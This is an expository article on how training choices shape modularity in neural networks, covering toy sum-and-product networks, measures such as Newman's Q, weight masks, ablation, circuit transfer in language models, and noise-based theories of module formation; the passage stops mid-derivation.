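# How training choices shape modularity inside neural networks

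## What it means for a network to be modular

An artificial neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on examples sets their values. The simplest kind is the feedforward network, which computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats these two steps layer by layer until it reaches the outputs. Each result of the nonlinear function is the activation of one unit, or neuron.

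Modularity is the degree to which a network has distinct parts with distinct jobs. It matters most when one network learns several tasks, since the network can use the same internal parts for all of them or keep separate parts for each. Training choices may push it either way. There is no agreed definition of modularity, and *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a review, describes the neural module as "not well defined" in AI research. A very small network is enough to define the terms.

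### One function, three layouts

Take a network that receives two numbers, a and b, and must output both a+b and ab. The sum is trivial. The product is less so, because weighting and adding a and b never yields ab, so the curve has to do the work. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, show that four hidden units (units between input and output) suffice. For small u, a smooth curve σ is close to

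σ(u) ≈ σ₀ + σ₁u + ½σ₂u²

Send u to one unit and −u to another. Add the two activations and the u terms cancel, which leaves the square of u plus a constant; subtract them and the squares cancel, which leaves u. So one pair of units supplies both a number and its square. With one pair for a+b and another for a−b, the product follows, since (a+b)² − (a−b)² = 4ab. (The approximation holds only for small numbers, so the network shrinks its inputs first and scales the answer back up.)

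Now for a version in which the two tasks share everything. Give one pair of units 2a+b and the other pair 2a−b. Both answers are still there:

ab = ⅛[(2a+b)² − (2a−b)²]

a+b = ¾(2a+b) − ¼(2a−b)

In the mixed network, all four hidden units feed both outputs. This is a *shared organisation*, in which both tasks use the same internal parts.

In a branched network that computes both the sum and the product of two numbers, a and b, the branches share only the early layers, which compute a+b and a−b. One branch carries a+b to the output. The other squares a+b and a−b and takes a quarter of the difference between the squares, which equals ab. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) builds a multiplier the same way. The sum is therefore both an output and a step in computing the product.

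In the split network, no weight joins the two halves. The half that adds needs only one hidden unit, provided that unit stays on a nearly straight stretch of its activation curve. The half that multiplies needs four, and it computes a+b again. This is a *local organisation*, in which each task uses its own parts of the network. It needs five hidden units, compared with four in the mixed network. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) grades the range between these extremes by overlap, from 100% when every task uses every hidden unit to 0% when no two tasks share one.

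The 2 and the 1 in the mixed network can be replaced by any nonzero p and q, with pairs for pa+qb and pa−qb. One of the pairs drops out of the sum only if p and q have the same absolute value. So among networks that give identical answers, most mix the inputs and few divide them neatly. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) makes the general point that early layers can mix the inputs arbitrarily as long as later layers undo the mixing, and that modular solutions fill a vanishingly small part of the space of all solutions.

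### Wiring and function

Each half of the split network is a *module*, a part that we can treat as a unit. It is a module in two senses, but a part of a network can easily be a module in one sense and not the other.

*Structural modularity* means that neurons are densely connected within groups and sparsely connected between them. In *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2024) treat *functional modularity* as the degree to which candidate modules, which need not coincide with the structural ones, perform specialised and distinct functions. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor for four marks of a functional module: it carries out part of a larger job, it responds only to certain inputs, damage to it leaves the other modules working, and it has limited access to information outside itself. The two halves of the split network have all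 of these marks except the second, because both halves receive a and b.

Replacing each pair of units in the mixed network with a small stack of layers gives it structural modularity without functional modularity. One stack takes 2a+b and returns that number and its square, and the other does the same for 2a−b. No weights connect the stacks, but damage to either one spoils both answers. Each stack does have its own function, but that function is neither addition nor multiplication. Functional modularity is always relative to some list of functions that a researcher has in mind.

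A network can also be modular in function without being modular in structure. Suppose a late layer represents a sum s and a product t with two units, one holding s+t and the other s−t. Switching off either unit makes both answers wrong. But s moves the two activations in the same direction, while t moves them in opposite directions, so removing the shared movement erases only the sum. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue on these grounds that mixed neurons do not rule out modular computation, since modules may not line up with individual neurons. A module can therefore be a direction in the space of activations as well as a set of neurons. It can also be a set of weights, as in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), who regard units as only connections between weights and the weights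 as the place where computation happens. The usual standard for identifying modules is double dissociation, in which removing one part harms one task and spares the other, and removing a different part does the reverse.

Csordás and colleagues also distinguish two properties that the word "modular" often covers. *Specialisation* is the degree to which a part serves one task or kind of input more than others. *Reuse* means that the same part performs the same operation wherever the network needs it. The branched network needs to square twice, for a+b and for a−b. If it has two squaring circuits, its parts are specialised but not reused. A network that works in steps could instead have one squaring circuit and run it twice. Reuse also differs from sharing. In the mixed network, both tasks use every hidden unit, yet no unit is a self-contained adder or multiplier that another task could use.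 Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, require both specialisation and reuse. A module must have a unique purpose, and the network must reuse it consistently for that purpose.

### How training settles on a layout

Training starts from random weights. A *loss* measures how wrong the outputs are. Here it could be the squared error on a+b plus the squared error on ab, averaged over many examples. The training procedure uses the gradient of the loss to find which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a little that way, and repeats.

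A *regulariser* is an extra term in the loss that depends on something other than the errors:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) gives neurons positions in space and penalises each weight by its size times the length of its connection. Without some such term, the prediction loss does not favour any of the three layouts, because all three can bring it close to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard losses and the most popular regularisers do not change when two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their connections.

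Three architectures recur in this literature besides the feedforward network. A *recurrent network* applies the same weights at every time step and carries its activations from one step to the next, so it can use one part several times in a row. A *transformer*, the design behind current language models, processes a sequence of text fragments in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and a small feedforward network then works on each position separately. A *mixture of experts* replaces that feedforward network with many small ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each input. Designers usually use it to make the model larger without increasing the computation for each input. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they mostly tune the router to spread the load evenly across experts,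 not to produce experts with a recognisable meaning.

A *training pressure* is any feature of the data, the loss or the architecture that makes one internal organisation easier to reach or lower in loss than another. The main candidates are below, each with the effect people usually expect.

| Pressure | In the small network | Usual prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Operation diversity | Ask for a−b, a/b and sin a as well | More separate parts, roughly one per operation |
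| Task families together or apart | Sums and products in every batch, or a long run of sums and then a long run of products | Together: shared parts. Apart: separate parts, or the later family overwrites the earlier |
| Goals that change over time | The target alternates between (a+b)+ab and (a+b)−ab | Modules for the recurring subproblems, with only the links between them changing |
| Penalties on weights | Extra loss for long connections, or for weights that join two groups | Structural modules, and with luck functional ones |
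| Noise in the neurons | Random error that grows with a unit's activation | Fewer mixed units, since a mixed unit passes its error to both outputs |
| Bottlenecks and limited capacity | Only four hidden units, or a channel between halves that carries one number | Scarce units: sharing. A narrow channel: specialised parts on either side |
| Mixture of experts | Two experts and a router | Each expert takes over one kind of input |
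| Adapters and confined updates | Train the sum, freeze it, add a few weights for the product | The new skill stays in the added weights |

Only some training choices act directly on function. A penalty on connections acts only on the wiring. Experts are separate by design, but Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, caution that architectural separation does not guarantee that they will take on meaningful roles.

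### Why more tasks could mean sharing or separation

The prediction for operation diversity is the least certain in the table, because there is a good argument for the opposite. More tasks leave fewer units for each, and a network without enough units has to use the same ones for several tasks. The small network's four hidden units are too few for the split layout.

The argument for separation is that tasks sharing weights can interfere with each other. In a shared unit, the error on the sum and the error on the product both push on each weight. When the pushes agree, training on one task improves the other, but when they conflict, progress on one undoes progress on the other. A weight that serves only one task avoids this conflict. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) uses the term "transfer-interference trade-off" for the choice of which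 parameters different inputs should share.

Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, describe two extremes for a system that can respond to N features of a stimulus in K ways, which makes NK tasks. At one extreme, tasks that use the same feature share a set of hidden units, so the network needs only N sets. Learning is faster because every task that uses a feature helps train its units. At the other extreme, each task has its own set, for NK sets in total. Learning is slower, but the network can carry out several tasks at once without crosstalk. With three features and three kinds of response, sharing requires three sets and separation requires nine.

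So the number of tasks alone is a poor predictor of modularity. Adding a−b to the outputs of the branched network requires no new operations because the early layers already compute it, but adding sin a gives the network no existing computation to reuse. The prediction has to depend on how many operations the tasks share and how much spare capacity the network has. An experiment that varies the number of tasks without tracking both can find that modularity rises or falls.

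### Why people want control over it

One reason to want modularity is that it makes a network easier to understand. Someone who wants to know how the split network multiplies can ignore half of it, which isn't possible with the mixed network. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), how to divide large models into parts worth studying is still an unsolved problem. The paper raises the hope of training networks that come "pre-carved" into such parts.

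Modularity could also let a developer remove an ability from a model by deleting the module that contains it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) starts from the overlap between the knowledge needed to make vaccines and the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A developer might want to give the full model to a vetted laboratory and a reduced one to everybody else. Training a separate model for each group of users is too expensive, and teaching one model to refuse leaves the ability in place. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) pursues the same aim by isolating the unwanted knowledge in a chosen subset of the parameters. A deleted ability can be easy to restore, however. Deleting the squaring branch of the small branched network removes the product, but a+b and a−b are still there, and somebody with a little data could train a new squarer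 on top of them.

Modularity can also help a network learn new tasks without losing old ones. When tasks arrive one after another, updates for the current task can ruin performance on earlier ones. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, to interference between gradients from different tasks. In the split network, training the half that multiplies cannot change the half that adds. An *adapter*, a small set of added weights trained for one task while the main network stays fixed, protects earlier tasks in the same way. Pfeiffer and colleagues add that adapters save storage, since each new task needs only its own adapter and not another copy of the model.

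The last motive is recombination, which the survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) discusses as combinatorial generalisation. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a network that must compute both a·b and (c+d)·e. If one multiplier handles both, it trains on all the data, including the wider range of numbers that c+d can produce, so a·b should also work on a wider range. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of parsing sentences in Guaraní, for which no annotated data exist. One can train a module for Guaraní and a module for parsing separately, then run them together. Recombination is the only one of these motives that requires reuse, and it can conflict with removal, because deleting a multiplier that many skills use damages all of them.

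## How researchers test whether a network has modules

A developer who wants to delete an ability needs to know that it depends on a particular part of the network and that other abilities do not depend on that part. The simplest tests use only the network's weights, which are the easiest thing to examine but cannot show this on their own.

### Measuring the wiring

The standard measure of structural modularity is Newman's Q, which takes its name from the physicist Mark Newman. Treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and divide the nodes into groups. Q compares the edges that lie inside the groups with the number that would lie there by chance:

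Q = Σ (e − a²), summed over the groups

Here e is the fraction of edges with both ends in the group, and a is the fraction of edge ends in the group. If edge ends were paired at random, a fraction a² of edges would have both ends in the group.

Suppose that a feedforward network has each layer cut into two equal halves, so that there are as many possible connections between the halves as within them. All the connections within the halves are present, and so is a fraction p of those between them. Then 1/(1+p) of the edges lie within a half. Each half has half of the edge ends, so the two squares add up to ½, and

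Q = 1/(1+p) − ½ = ½ (1−p)/(1+p)

Q is 0 when every connection between the two halves is present (p = 1), 0.41 when a tenth of them are, 0.49 when a hundredth are, and 0.5, the maximum for two groups, when none are. So Q changes little as the two halves go from fairly well connected to almost cut off. Béna and Goodman vary this same fraction in their two-module digit experiments.

Q also depends on how evenly the groups divide the network. The small split network described earlier, with one part that adds and one that multiplies, has 15 weights, and 12 of them belong to the multiplying part. If the two inputs are grouped with that part, only two weights connect the groups. Q is still only 0.10, because a group that large would contain most of the weights by chance.

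Researchers need a division of the network before they can compute Q. A real network has far too many possible divisions to try them all, so they often use spectral clustering to choose one. This method gives each neuron a few coordinates, computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix of connection strengths, so that strongly connected neurons are close together, and then groups nearby neurons. Researchers score the result with a clusterability measure such as the normalised cut, which adds up the share of each group's connection strength that leads out of the group. A lower value means a cleaner division. In the two-halves example, the normalised cut equals 2p/(1+p), or 0.18 when p is 0.1.

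These scores need a baseline, because a search for the best division will find one with a positive Q even in a random graph. Versions that use the sizes of the weights can also change when the network's outputs do not. Many networks use an activation function that returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. In such a network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the sizes of the weights without changing any output.

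The larger problem is that wiring scores don't measure function. Csordás and colleagues accept that clustering finds some modular structure in ordinary networks, but object that it doesn't show whether the clusters correspond to functions. For example, the two disconnected stacks described earlier would score as well as a separate adder and multiplier.

### Weight masks

Csordás and colleagues start from the function instead. They train a network on a whole problem, freeze its weights, and search for the weights that one subtask needs. To do this, they give each weight an on/off switch, and the switches together form a mask. During the search, each switch is on at random with its own probability, which starts at 0.9. Training adjusts only these probabilities, using a loss that combines the error on the subtask with a term that pushes every probability down. (An on/off switch has no useful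 gradient, so the method computes the gradient from a smooth approximation while still running the network with on/off switches.) The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. The switches have to be binary because a mask that could rescale weights might change the function of the network being inspected.

The researchers then test the masked network on the other subtask. They also invert the mask, deleting the weights it had kept, and test what the rest of the network can still do.

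Csordás and colleagues test specialisation with a network that adds or multiplies two-digit numbers modulo 100. Both operations use the same input and output units, and an extra input specifies which one to perform. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers between them, so the network tended to put different operations in different weights. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. This makes the usual overlap score (shared weights divided by all weights that either operation uses) hard to interpret, since it could not exceed about 0.26 even if multiplication used all of addition's weights. The researchers therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the number in the smaller of the two operations' sets.

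A feedforward network left with only its addition weights tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps from step to step, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that the two operations were less separate in the LSTM. Csordás and colleagues doubt that the separation is enough to prevent one task from interfering with another.

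To test for reuse, researchers trained networks to compute a+b and c+d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A single adder could handle both. A feedforward network cannot run two sums through the same weights at once, so it received one pair of numbers at a time. When the researchers deleted the weights that the mask for a+b had kept, the feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20% on a+b but was still 94% on c+d. The LSTM's accuracy was 2% on a+b and 100% on c+d. Guessing would give 1%. The networks had learned addition separately for each pair, so whether they shared weights depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operations were the same.

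A harder version gave the same result. The researchers trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. They reset the first layer for every task so that it could learn to undo the shuffle while the later layers stayed the same. The network still used fresh weights for each new task and shared old ones only when it ran out of free ones. It shared much more in its later layers when the researchers gave old weights a higher initial probability than unused ones (about 0.88 against 0.27). Their explanation is that reuse requires the network to bring different data to the same place in the same format, but ordinary weights transform data whenever they move it.

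Researchers have also used masks to find weights that serve particular combinations of inputs. In one experiment, a network first learned to translate a full range of commands, such as "jump twice", into sequences of actions, so its weights were sufficient for all of them. The researchers then trained masks on a restricted set of commands that still illustrated every rule. The masked networks did much worse on the commands left out, which would not happen if the network used the same weights to apply a rule in every command. In image classifiers, removing the weights that only one class needed sharply reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on the others.

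Ordinary training produced a fair amount of specialisation and very little reuse. The inverted masks are the better evidence for this, because training a mask is itself a search, with one on-off choice per weight, and it might assemble a subnetwork that works alone but that the full network does not use in that way. But Csordás and colleagues point out that the inverted mask can only analyse sets of weights that do not overlap.

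### Ablation and double dissociation

In an ablation, researchers switch off part of a network to see which abilities suffer. A single ablation is easy to misread. If removing one part ruins multiplication but spares addition, multiplication may just be more fragile, and any damage of that size might have had the same effect. Researchers can rule this out by finding a double dissociation, in which removing a different part ruins addition but spares multiplication.

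Saha and colleagues turn double dissociation into a score. They measure how much accuracy each task loses when its own part of the network is removed, and how much it loses when the other task's part is removed. The score is the smaller of the two own-part losses minus the larger of the two other-part losses, or zero if the result is negative. For example, if removing task 1's part lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task 1 and 10 on task 2, and removing task 2's part lowers it by 50 points on task 2 and 5 on task 1, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

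The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the missing activations. Setting them to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Substituting the average activation, or the activation from some other input, disturbs the network less. An ablation can also make a part look less important than it was, because networks can compensate for damage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that when researchers disable an important attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention step) in a language model, other heads increase their contribution.

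### Circuits and their transfer

Researchers studying language models mostly look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components found sufficient to carry out a task. The components are usually attention heads, the feedforward blocks that follow them, and the connections between them. In a typical method, researchers run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the information needed for the answer. They then replace the signal along one connection with the signal from the corrupted run. If the output hardly changes, they drop the connection. They repeat this for the other connections, and the ones they keep form the circuit.

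Researchers can compare the circuits for two tasks in two ways. They can measure overlap, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. They can also measure transfer by keeping only the circuit for task A and testing it on task B. Transfer is closer to what researchers want to know, which is whether the same parts can do both tasks.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) report a clear case of circuits for one task performing poorly on another. They score a circuit at 1 if it matches the full model and at 0 if it does no better than a model with every component disrupted. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit for adding numbers scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the task of identifying which object is in which box. The circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on its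 own task and 0.12 on addition.

### Directions instead of neurons

All of these tests need a list of candidate parts, and neurons may be the wrong candidates. In the earlier example, where one unit holds s+t and another holds s−t, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees separates the two quantities. If one unit instead holds s and the other s+t, a change in s moves both activations, while a change in t moves only the second. These two directions are not at right angles, so no rotation can separate s and t, but subtracting the first activation from the second isolates t.

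Saha and colleagues build a hierarchy on this idea. They multiply a network's activations by a matrix and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks, one for each of two tasks and one for everything else. At the strictest level, the matrix can only reorder the neurons. At the next level, it can rotate the space. At the loosest level, it can be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how much it stretches some directions relative to others. The levels are nested because, in this scheme, every reordering counts as a rotation and every rotation is invertible.

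The researchers tested recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned 11 cognitive tasks with more than 95% accuracy on each. They chose a pair of tasks, one that requires responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and another that requires picking the stronger of two stimuli. They trained the matrix so that a simple linear readout from each block could perform that block's task. Then they ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, converted back to the original coordinates, and measured accuracy on both tasks.

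Some of the networks used a softplus activation, which stays near zero for negative inputs and rises steadily for positive ones. Others used tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Their double dissociation scores were:

| Permitted way of dividing the activations | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

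A search for a better assignment of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. (The general map should do at least as well as the rotation. Its slightly lower softplus score presumably reflects an imperfect search.)

A flexible enough matrix could create separation that is not in the network, so Saha and colleagues tested for this in ten tanh networks that judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Trained matrices scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for matrices trained on shuffled answers. Scores were also low, as they should be, for pairs of the 11 tasks that share their main computation, where the best score at any setting of the linear map was 0.052. The evidence for real but rotated modules is good in these small recurrent networks. It is weaker for image and language models, because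 researchers measured which images or sentences lay close together in each block but did not test how removing a block affects behaviour.

A network does not necessarily depend on information that researchers can read out of it, so the popular shortcut of relying on such readouts can mislead. In the same motion and colour networks, a single direction in the activations accounted for 77% of the variance in motion strength, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

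Measured by units, the softplus network is modular and the tanh network is not modular at all. After a rotation, the gap is smaller but still large. A training pressure that raises the unit score may have separated two computations, or it may have aligned already separate computations with neurons. Researchers can only distinguish these outcomes by measuring modularity both by units and after a rotation. Alignment alone still has some value because it makes the modules easier to find and delete.

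### When circuits differ and functions do not

Researchers often treat differences between circuits as evidence of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this inference by holding the task fixed and varying only how common the words were. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some distracting words, then A B C, and the model has to produce D. The words come from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture of all four. The researchers used five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted 75 circuits, three for each model and condition, each from a fresh sample of prompts.

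The circuits looked specialised at first. In all five models, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly but reliably more than two from different bands. In the largest model, the overlaps were 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were bigger.

The researchers then took the connections common to all five conditions and added the connections unique to one band. If the unique connections were specialized for that band, they should have helped it far more than the others. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the other bands. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on their own band. Adding the same number of random connections had almost no effect. Between 87% and 93% of the unique connections appeared in only one of the three extractions,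 so most of them were not stable.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" and explain it by redundancy. If a model has several routes that can each do a job, a pruning method keeps some and drops others, and a slight difference in the inputs can change which ones it keeps. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The results were consistent when the researchers swapped internal states between bands. In those models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time.

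A negative result like this is informative only if the method can detect a real difference. To test this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model has to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation showed a double dissociation: removing attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, and removing feedforward blocks did the reverse. The researchers then applied the circuit method to these six models without using the ablation results, and it detected the separation in every one. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

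This positive control makes the main finding much more credible, but it used four-layer models and two completely different rules. A partial separation in a larger model would be harder to detect. Each band's own connections still helped it slightly more than they helped the other bands, by 0.016 to 0.029. The researchers attribute this advantage to the ablation method because it disappeared when they set the missing activations to zero. But zeroing also left the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare, so that argument is weaker for them. A repeat on subject–verb agreement again found broad transfer, with a reliable advantage from a band's own connections in only one of the five models.

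Overlap was a more misleading measure of modularity in larger models. The share of a circuit's connections common to all conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest, so someone who measured only overlap would have concluded that scale makes networks more modular. Yet transfer between bands was better in the largest model than in the smallest.

### When a circuit matters to every task

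A circuit can also pass an ablation test for reasons unrelated to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits in five language models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They built each circuit twice, once from whole attention heads and feedforward blocks and once from individual neurons inside the blocks. A component entered a task's circuit if it was among the top 10% for at least half of the task's examples.

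Removing a task's whole-component circuit usually hurt that task more than removing a random set of components of the same size and with the same mix of heads and blocks. Li and Subramani also tested each task after removing the circuits of the other five tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its performance by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when they used one method of finding circuits, and by 5.4 points more when they used a second method.

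The circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same components. In one Llama model, 14 feedforward blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of those heads mostly attended to the beginning of the text, whatever the task. Even removing the components unique to one task's circuit usually harmed the other tasks about as much as that task. Addition was the exception, since removing its unique components cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

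Circuits made of neurons gave the opposite result, with real separation between tasks. Performance on a task fell 27 to 29 points more when its own neurons were removed than when another task's were. But a task's circuit typically contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for any single example, so it accounted for little of how the model handled that example. For circuits made of whole components, the figure was 78% to 89%. A claim that a language model is or isn't modular therefore means little unless it specifies the size of the parts.

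The results also depend on the method used to find circuits. Li and Subramani found that the circuits their two methods produced for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits one method produced for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Researchers comparing a network trained under pressure to be modular with an ordinary one therefore have to use the same method on both, or the difference in method could hide the effect of training.

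### When one circuit hides two mechanisms

The opposite error is to mistake separate mechanisms for a shared one. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from an equal mix of addition problems and box problems. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as the two separate circuits did on their own tasks. Someone looking only at those scores could miss that the circuit combined two largely different mechanisms. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, and 28% from both.

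The researchers then looked within single tasks, varying the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and comparing 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. In one model, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant and 0.27 on retrieving the eighth.

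These results are compatible with those on word frequency, since a longer list or a passive sentence may well require a different computation, while a rarer word may not. The one-way transfers are harder to interpret. In the copying experiments, a large circuit often transferred to the easier condition because it contained most of the smaller one. Rai and colleagues ruled out that explanation by using circuits of equal size, but one mechanism could still include another or partly overlap with it. Overlap scores did little to distinguish the cases, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way.

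The way researchers test a circuit can also mislead them. Many keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the method did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. In their largest model, the looser rule raised the score of the connections common to all conditions by 0.85, enough to make an inadequate circuit look nearly complete. A study that uses the looser rule can therefore report a shared mechanism even when the selected connections alone would fail the test.

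### What a fair test of a training pressure needs

Researchers first need a control network with the same architecture, data, amount of training and initial weights, but without the penalty or other pressure under study. Ordinary training already separates addition from multiplication to some extent, and the softplus networks scored 0.59 without any pressure to be modular. A high score in a network trained under pressure is therefore not evidence that the pressure had an effect. Comparing a mix of different models does not replace this control. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled their five models, the size of a circuit correlated almost perfectly (0.96) with the share of its connections common to all conditions, but within a single model the average correlation was 0.01.

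The twins also have to be about equally accurate. Ablation scores measure lost accuracy, and a network that is right 40% of the time cannot lose 50 points. So a penalty that makes a network worse at both tasks can lower its double dissociation score without making its parts any less separate. Poor performance can also distort circuits. The smallest Pythia model got between 30% and 67% of the copying problems right, depending on the band, and only its circuits were smaller for rare words. They also transferred least well. If a pressure slows learning, researchers can compare the twins at the points in training where their accuracy matches.

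Researchers need to train with several random seeds because otherwise identical training can produce different layouts. The ten small transformers with the copying rule and the memorised table differed only in their seeds. Three failed to learn both rules, and one of the seven that did failed the check for separate routes. With a single seed, a researcher could have reported either outcome. Researchers also need to repeat the measurement on each network, since in the largest Pythia model only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three extractions from the same band.

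Finally, each test needs its own chance baseline. For Q or a clusterability score, the baseline is the same graph with its weights shuffled. For an ablation, it is a random set of parts of the same size and type, and for a linear map, a random map with the same amount of stretching. Overlap between circuits also needs a baseline, because two large subsets of the same network will share members by chance. The circuits for the copying rule and the memorised table overlapped by 0.211, but their sizes alone would have produced an overlap of 0.141, so the measured overlap is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears.

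## Theories of when separate parts cost less than mixed ones

Mixed networks vastly outnumber separate ones, so training a network only to reduce its error on four unrelated functions of four different inputs will almost never produce four separate channels. Theorists have therefore looked for a penalty that mixing would increase, and their candidates include the noise and energy use of neurons. Rival theories hold that gradient descent favors sharing anyway, because parts that serve many tasks learn faster.

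### Why weight decay leaves mixing free

The most common regulariser is *weight decay*, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. To see why it does not favour separation, take a network that has to copy two inputs, x₁ and x₂, to two outputs through two hidden units. The units are linear, meaning that they pass on their weighted sums unchanged. In the separate layout, one unit carries x₁ and the other carries x₂. Two weights of 1 lead in and two lead out, so the squares add up to 4. In the mixed layout, the units carry

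u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

and the outputs recover x₁ as (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and x₂ as (u₁ + u₂)/√2. There are now eight weights of size 1/√2, and their squares also add up to 8 × ½ = 4.

The same holds for any rotation R of the hidden layer. Let W₁ be the matrix of incoming weights and W₂ the matrix of outgoing weights. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ doesn't change the function the network computes, because RᵀR is the identity and so W₂RᵀRW₁ = W₂W₁. It doesn't change the sum of squared weights either, because rotating a vector preserves its length.

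The proof holds exactly only for linear hidden layers. With a nonlinear activation function, rotating the layer usually changes what the network computes, so the competing mixed network is harder to write down. Qian and colleagues suspect that weight decay will not produce modules in nonlinear networks either, and their simulations are consistent with this.

### What noise adds to the loss

Inspired by Boolean circuits that evolve into modules when random bit flips disturb them, Qian and colleagues asked whether noisy neurons would have the same effect on networks trained by gradient descent. They gave the activity hᵢ of each hidden unit i a random error with mean zero and variance σ²|hᵢ|^α. The exponent α sets how the noise grows with activity. At α = 0, the noise is constant. At α = 1, it resembles the Poisson noise of many real neurons, whose variance is proportional to their firing rate.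 At α = 2, the typical size of the error is proportional to the activity.

An output that receives unit i through the weight wₖᵢ now contains that unit's noise multiplied by wₖᵢ. Square the output error and average over the noise. The products of noise and existing error average to zero because the noise has mean zero. The products of two different units' noise also average to zero because they are independent. Only the squared noise terms are left:

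added loss = σ² Σᵢ |hᵢ|^α Σₖ wₖᵢ²

At α = 0, this formula reduces to weight decay on the outgoing weights, which no rotation can change. When α is above zero, the added loss also depends on the activity of individual units, which changes under rotation.

Mixing can then raise or lower the loss, depending on how sparse the data are. In the copying network with Poisson noise, each unit's squared outgoing weights add up to 1 in both layouts, so the added loss is σ² times the total absolute activity. With sparse data, where only one input is nonzero at a time, the total is |x₁| in the separate layout and 1.41|x₁| in the mixed one (|x₁|/√2 in each of two units), so separation adds less loss. With dense data, where both inputs vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, the average total is 1.00 in the separate layout and 0.94 in the mixed one, so mixing adds slightly less.

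Qian and colleagues observed the sparse case in a linear network with four inputs and 32 hidden units. With Poisson noise and one nonzero input per example, the hidden units divided into separate groups, one for each input. For such data, the loss added by the noise reduces to a penalty on each unit equal to the sum of its squared outgoing weights times the sum of its absolute incoming weights. This penalty also produced separate groups when the inputs were dense and there was no noise. Penalties on the absolute weights alone or the squared weights alone did not.

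For α = 2, the linear case has an exact answer. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, a unit's mean squared activity is proportional to the sum of its squared incoming weights. The added loss is therefore proportional to

Σᵢ (sum of squared incoming weights) × (sum of squared outgoing weights)

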